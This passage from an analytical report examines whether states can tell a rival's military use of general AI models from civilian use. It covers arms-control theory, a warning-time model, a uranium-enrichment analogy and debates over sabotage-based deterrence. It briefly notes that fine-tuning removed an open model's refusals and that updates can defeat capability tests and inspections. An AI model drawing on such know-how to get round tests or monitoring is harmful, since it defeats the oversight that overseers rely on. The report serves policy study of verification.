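Scaffolding involves no training, so there is no backward pass or weight update to detect. If a navy connected a commercial model to its radar logs and intercepts, a perfect detector would classify the work as inference, just as it would for a router company's support assistant. The 16-chip limit would not prevent this use, because one chip can answer a ten-step question in about five minutes. Scher and colleagues say their framework focuses on preventing training, and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

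Checks on data come closest to showing what a model is for. Baker and colleagues would have owners declare data that includes the prompts and answers from large deployments, and prompts can reveal a great deal. But only deployments on thousands of chips would have to declare them, and an intelligence office with a few hundred analysts needs far fewer chips. Inspectors would also be asking a rival to let them run tests on its intelligence agencies' prompts. The databases, sensor feeds and software that give the model its military role run mostly on ordinary processors, which none of these methods monitor.

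## What rival states can infer, and how much warning they get

Sensors on chips cannot reveal what a model is for, so governments have to judge a rival's intentions by other means. They had the same problem with rockets, satellites and nuclear plants, but still reached agreements about some of them.

### Why states can limit some technologies and not others

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, rated 24 military technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. When it is low, a state needs more information from spies or inspectors to check that a rival is keeping an agreement. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is high, the host has more to fear from inspectors because they will see things they did not come to check. An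 inspector in a drone factory could learn about a country's other drones and its companies' trade secrets, whereas an inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's tanks.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties, with several ways to verify them | Warships and aircraft: treaties that states check with their own intelligence or with limited inspections |
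| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: almost no treaties |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone" because states need close inspections to trust an agreement, but such inspections are too risky to allow.

How easily rivals can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones can change over time. In 1964, talks on freezing missile numbers failed because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, and refused American demands to inspect both. By the early 1970s, missiles were in buried silos while larger space rockets flew from well-known sites, so the Americans dropped the demand and the two sides agreed on limits. Satellites became harder to judge over the same period. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite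 to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviets asked for the American Space Shuttle to be put on a list of banned weapons. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe judge how easily a technology's military and civilian uses can be told apart by its physical features, how states develop it, how they deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from civilian to military use. AI's uses are hard to tell apart by all four measures. Los Alamos and the Swiss supercomputing centre use the same chips, military and civilian models share their pre-training, both usually run in data centres, and narrow fine-tuning can take only days. AI also has uses throughout armies and economies, so Vaynman and Volpe expect it to fall into the "dead zone" for arms control.

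This is a reasonable prediction, but their data support it only indirectly, and the argument about inspections is more persuasive. They left out technologies that merely support weapons, such as microprocessors and communications, and much military AI is of that kind. The dead zone also contains only five cases. One, biotechnology, produced a treaty, though without any means of verification. They count another, motor vehicles, as strong support, although they record no attempt to negotiate limits on them.

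### Hickey's four factors

Hickey, who wrote *The GPT Dilemma* while at OpenAI, applies these ideas to general AI models and asks what an outsider could learn at each point in a model's life:

- **Inputs.** Data, algorithms and computing power suit almost any purpose. Hickey rates the distinguishability of algorithms as very low, data as low, and compute as low to medium, because outsiders can at least track chips.
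- **Capabilities.** The more general a model is, the less an outsider can tell about its purpose from its abilities. Long-term planning helps with military strategy, but businesses want it too. Outsiders may also be unsure what a model can do, whereas they usually know the range of a missile.
- **System uses.** Hickey rates hardware as highly distinguishable and software as moderately so.
- **Deployment.** Outsiders can tell more if armies use specialised models, and less if civilian improvements carry over directly into military use.

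The military benefit of commercial progress can be expressed as a ratio of a new model's military improvement to its civilian improvement. If a model is 10 percent better than its predecessor at civilian work and 8 percent better at military work, the ratio is 0.8, and a rival has reason to worry about every commercial release. Hickey judged in 2024 that the ratio was low, since armed forces had barely begun to use these models. That judgement is out of date for office work and analysis, because Pentagon staff now use commercial models widely, but it may still hold for weapons.

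Hickey's main claim is that general models make it easier to move from civilian to military work. Older military AI did one job, which limited what a rival had to fear. In 2009, Vladimir Putin supported an American deployment of the Aegis missile defence system, which could stop short- and medium-range missiles but would have done little against Russia's long-range ones. A more general model might apply what it learned about one kind of missile to another, so a rival could no longer infer from a system's limited abilities that its owner's aims were limited. Aegis would still need different interceptors to stop long-range missiles.

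Hickey's paper gives no measured costs. The fine-tuning projects described earlier support the claim that fine-tuning is cheap when a small team adds military knowledge, but not when the goal is broad professional skill, which took Cursor several times the compute used to train the original model.

Hickey is concerned about the security dilemma, in which one state arms itself out of fear, and its neighbour sees this as a threat and arms in turn. Theorists usually ask whether a rival's weapons are for attack or defence. With general AI models, a state first has to work out whether the rival is doing anything military at all.

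### Do the remedies survive a software update?

Hickey takes four remedies from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted missiles, checked serial numbers and watched the weapons being destroyed. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe one of the harder cases, in which the banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable physical test.

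The treaty is an awkward model for AI. Vaynman and Volpe class these missiles as easy to distinguish from civilian technology. But inspections might reveal other weapons, so the two sides agreed to end inspections after a set period. Inspecting AI carries the same risk, and violations are also hard to recognise.

Hickey's first remedy is red lines, such as a ban on models that can copy themselves or whose abilities are too general. A ban on a dangerous ability remains effective after a software change only if the tests account for such changes. OpenAI removed refusals from its own open model with further training, so a test of the model as released would have understated what it could do. Inspectors could fine-tune the model before testing it, as Shavit proposes, but could not anticipate every dataset or tool.

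Hickey suggests **information sharing** through a digital version of the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. In the digital version, states would test each other's models. But a test result applies to only one version of a model, and a fine-tuning run like the worked example could make the result obsolete in two days. Hickey also concedes that states would hold back the most sensitive results, such as evidence that a model can track mobile nuclear launchers.

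**National technical means**, a state's own satellites and sensors, would detect the effects of a software change only if it led to visible behaviour. They would pick up new patrol routes or missile movements, but not better analysis of intercepted messages.

Fine-tuning weakens limits on weapons platforms the least. Replacing the model inside a drone does not change the drone's range or payload, and inspectors can count drones. But an updated model could make each drone better at finding targets, and Hickey admits that inspectors could hardly confirm which model a weapon was running, because its owner can easily change the software. Platform limits also don't cover intelligence analysis, cyber operations or AI research, which need no platform.

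### A simple model of warning time

Even when a rival does recognise a military use, it may do so too late. The time it has left can be written as:

warning time = conversion time + integration time − detection delay

A rival's warning time is the conversion time plus the integration time, minus the detection delay. Conversion time is how long a state needs to adapt a finished general model by training it or building software around it. Integration time covers testing, security approval, connecting the model to sensors or weapons, and training staff. The detection delay runs from the start of conversion until the rival realises what is happening. The rival can act before the first military use only if its warning time exceeds the time it needs to respond. If the warning time is negative, the rival finds out after the model is in use.

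Suppose an army spends 30 days fine-tuning a model to help find targets, then 210 days integrating it. The 210 days is an assumption based on ChatGPT, which took about seven months to reach an unclassified Pentagon platform, and a targeting system would probably take longer. If a rival notices 90 days after the fine-tuning starts, it has 150 days of warning. This is enough time to protest, move its launchers or change its communications, but not to develop a new weapon if that takes two years. Cutting the fine-tuning from 30 days to two would still leave 122 days of warning, so faster fine-tuning makes little difference in this case.

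Suppose an intelligence service fine-tunes a model for cyber operations in two days and can use it immediately because its operators already have computers and network access. If a rival notices 30 days after the fine-tuning began, it finds out 28 days after the model was ready. Better surveillance could give the rival at most two days' warning, even with instant detection. If the model needs no fine-tuning and the service only reallocates chips that had been serving customers, the rival can get no advance warning.

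| | Conversion | Integration | Detection delay | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting support | 30 days | 210 days | 90 days | 150 days |
| Cyber operations | 2 days | 0 | 30 days | −28 days |
| AI research | 0 | 0 | 30 days | −30 days |

Negative warning, which means noticing an activity only after it has started, is less serious for AI research than for a cyberattack. An attack can do its damage on the first day, while research has to run for some time before it gives a state a decisive advantage. If that took six months, a rival that noticed after 30 days would still have five months to respond.

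A state can also get more warning by treating pre-training as the start of a military project. If it notices a 90-day run after 30 days, it gains 60 days before the model exists. But it would then have to treat every commercial run of that size as a possible military project.

The formula leaves out several complications. The stages can overlap, which shortens the total. A state can also integrate a harmless model first and replace it later with a more capable one. Replacing Anthropic's models took the Pentagon months, but a state in a hurry could skip some tests. A rival also cannot know its detection delay in advance, since it does not know what it has missed.

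### The comparison with uranium

Nuclear officials worried about short warning times long before AI. A civilian enrichment plant can produce material for a bomb, and most of the enrichment work is already done by the time the uranium is enriched enough for an ordinary reactor.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from about 0.7 percent in natural uranium to around 4.5 percent for reactor fuel or 90 percent for weapons. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. For a plant that turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of waste, the standard formula is:

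separative work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Here p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. If the waste contains 0.3 percent, producing one kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units. The table shows how many of those units are still needed if the plant starts from partly enriched uranium and feeds any leftovers of natural grade back in.

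| Starting material | Units still needed | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | 193 | None |
| Reactor fuel, 4.5% | 46 | 76% |
| 20% | 16 | 92% |
| 60% | 4 | 98% |

Most of the work in enriching uranium is removing the unwanted atoms. Natural uranium has about seven atoms of uranium-235 in every thousand. An enrichment plant has to remove about 840 of the other atoms to reach 4.5 percent uranium-235, and only about 150 more to reach 90 percent.

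A general AI model resembles partly enriched uranium, since the civilian developer has already done most of the computing. The share of work remaining is even smaller for the model. Fine-tuning Apertus on a billion tokens would add 0.007 percent to its pre-training compute, whereas enriching uranium from 60 percent to 90 percent still requires about 2 percent of the total work.

Fine-tuned models are harder for a state to monitor than enriched uranium. Diverting uranium leaves a shortfall in the inspectors' accounts, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Uranium enriched to 90 percent has few civilian uses, so finding it is strong evidence of a military purpose, while a model fine-tuned on army manuals might belong to a publisher or a university. Enriching uranium further also requires a suitable plant, while anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it on eight chips.

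States also accepted nuclear inspections because these revealed little beyond nuclear activity. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 let countries produce fissile material if international inspectors could verify that its use was peaceful. Vaynman and Volpe report that West German officials worried about industrial espionage but not about exposing their armed forces, and that they recognised inspections could reassure Moscow. Inspecting AI in the same way might expose an army's intelligence, logistics and communications all at once.

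### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that expects little warning may try to deter its rival from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter any rival's bid for AI dominance by responding with preventive sabotage. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres, which would give the target chances to back down. States would also need ways to tell destabilising projects from acceptable use, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers.

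Cheap repurposing makes it hard for rivals to tell permitted uses of AI from prohibited ones. A threat deters only if the target expects to be left alone when it complies. If a rival cannot tell whether thousands of AI agents are writing software for customers or designing the next model, a company that stays within the limits may still be attacked, so it has less reason to comply.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, describes a very short "breakout" distance between acceptable uses of AI, such as automated software development, and a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that disables a nuclear arsenal. Developers can also add abilities later through post-training and scaffolding, so a rival that tested a model early might miss them. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state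 needs the information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached, and AI developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved version. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a state loses about as much by giving up its project to avoid sabotage as it would if a rival sabotaged it.

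Others question whether the necessary conditions can last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that all the relevant actors must already believe in the threat, and that improvements in chips and algorithms will probably make the arrangement temporary. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), laboratories' security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to see inside.

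Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human direction is a useful red line. They say most projections put superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, months to years after that point, so rivals could respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise lines, since nobody has taken down the American power grid in a cyberattack even though the United States has never specified exactly what would provoke a nuclear response.

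A blackout is obvious, so deterring attacks on the grid means threatening to punish an act that everyone can see. MAIM depends on recognising preparations before they succeed, so the grid example does not resolve the objection about monitoring. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that the leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large to hide. Sabotage could therefore slow the creation of a much stronger model, but it could do little about the repurposing of an existing one, since the weights may exist in many copies.

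### React to capability, wait for use or accept uncertainty

A state that cannot tell what a rival's model is for can treat the capability itself as the threat and try to restrict chips, steal models or sabotage training. Abecassis would limit chip manufacturing and large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. These limits would not restrict strong models already available for download.

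Judging a rival's AI program only by its chips produces false alarms, which could do serious harm. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips and sabotaging what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. China might retaliate. Arnold also describes how fear of sabotage could make each side want to strike first. Looking only at chips could also lead a state to underestimate a rival. DeepSeek's R1, which surprised many American officials, took much less hardware than they expected a strong model to need.

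A state that responds only after a rival uses a repurposed model avoids attacking innocent projects. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a similar approach for technologies in the dead zone, with rules about behaviour instead of possession, because outsiders can observe what a state does more easily than what it could do. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a disinformation campaign, but it is much worse for an attack that disables a country's command network. Hickey notes that victims of cyberattacks often struggle to identify the attacker or tell whether an intruder came to spy or to destroy.

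Accepting uncertainty means preparing for a rival that may already have converted its models. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry resilient enough that a rival would gain less by attacking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. In the warning-time model, a government does part of its response in advance, so it needs less time after a warning. It can repair software flaws, disperse its forces and keep communications that work without a network. It pays for these measures whether or not the threat is real, and the rival may still gain an advantage in intelligence or research, which hardening cannot prevent.

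How early a government should act, and on how much evidence, depends on how much damage a surprise could do. A government that thinks a rival's first use might be decisive has the most reason to act early, even if its evidence is weak.

### The opposing case

For the most capable models, stated purpose may not matter to rival states. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, since the United States could change its mind. In that case, large training runs are the right thing to monitor, and the difficulty of detecting later conversions is a minor problem. The same argument applies less strongly to hacking. Any government that knows a rival has a model as strong as Claude Mythos Preview should prepare for attacks, whatever licence or access policy its developer announces.

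This argument is persuasive for abilities that would be dangerous in any hostile hands and that only a few models have. It is less useful when many models reach the same level, because a rival learns nothing from knowing that a state has one of them. Hendrycks and Khoja report that two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, also doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. If they are right, states will care more about what others do with broadly similar models.

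Military use also tends to leave traces, such as the tenders that named DeepSeek, the paper on ChatBIT and the lawsuits over the Pentagon's purchases. Hickey notes that, besides testing, armed forces have to train staff in new ways of working, and that the models of 2024 were not robust enough for many battlefield jobs. Drones have to run models on board, within tight limits on weight and power, so they often use different models from commercial assistants.

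These cases probably overstate how visible military use is, since nobody can count the projects that went unnoticed. They also come mostly from large organisations that needed suppliers, users and approvals. A small unit working on classified data would have no reason to publish. Rivals are therefore most likely to notice the slow conversions, which already give them the most warning.

Hickey thinks AI models that can compare satellite images, intercepts, purchases and troop movements could help intelligence services recognise a rival's intentions, partly because the rival would have to falsify all of these sources consistently to deceive them. But the same models make false documents and images cheaper to produce, and Hickey leaves open which effect will be larger.
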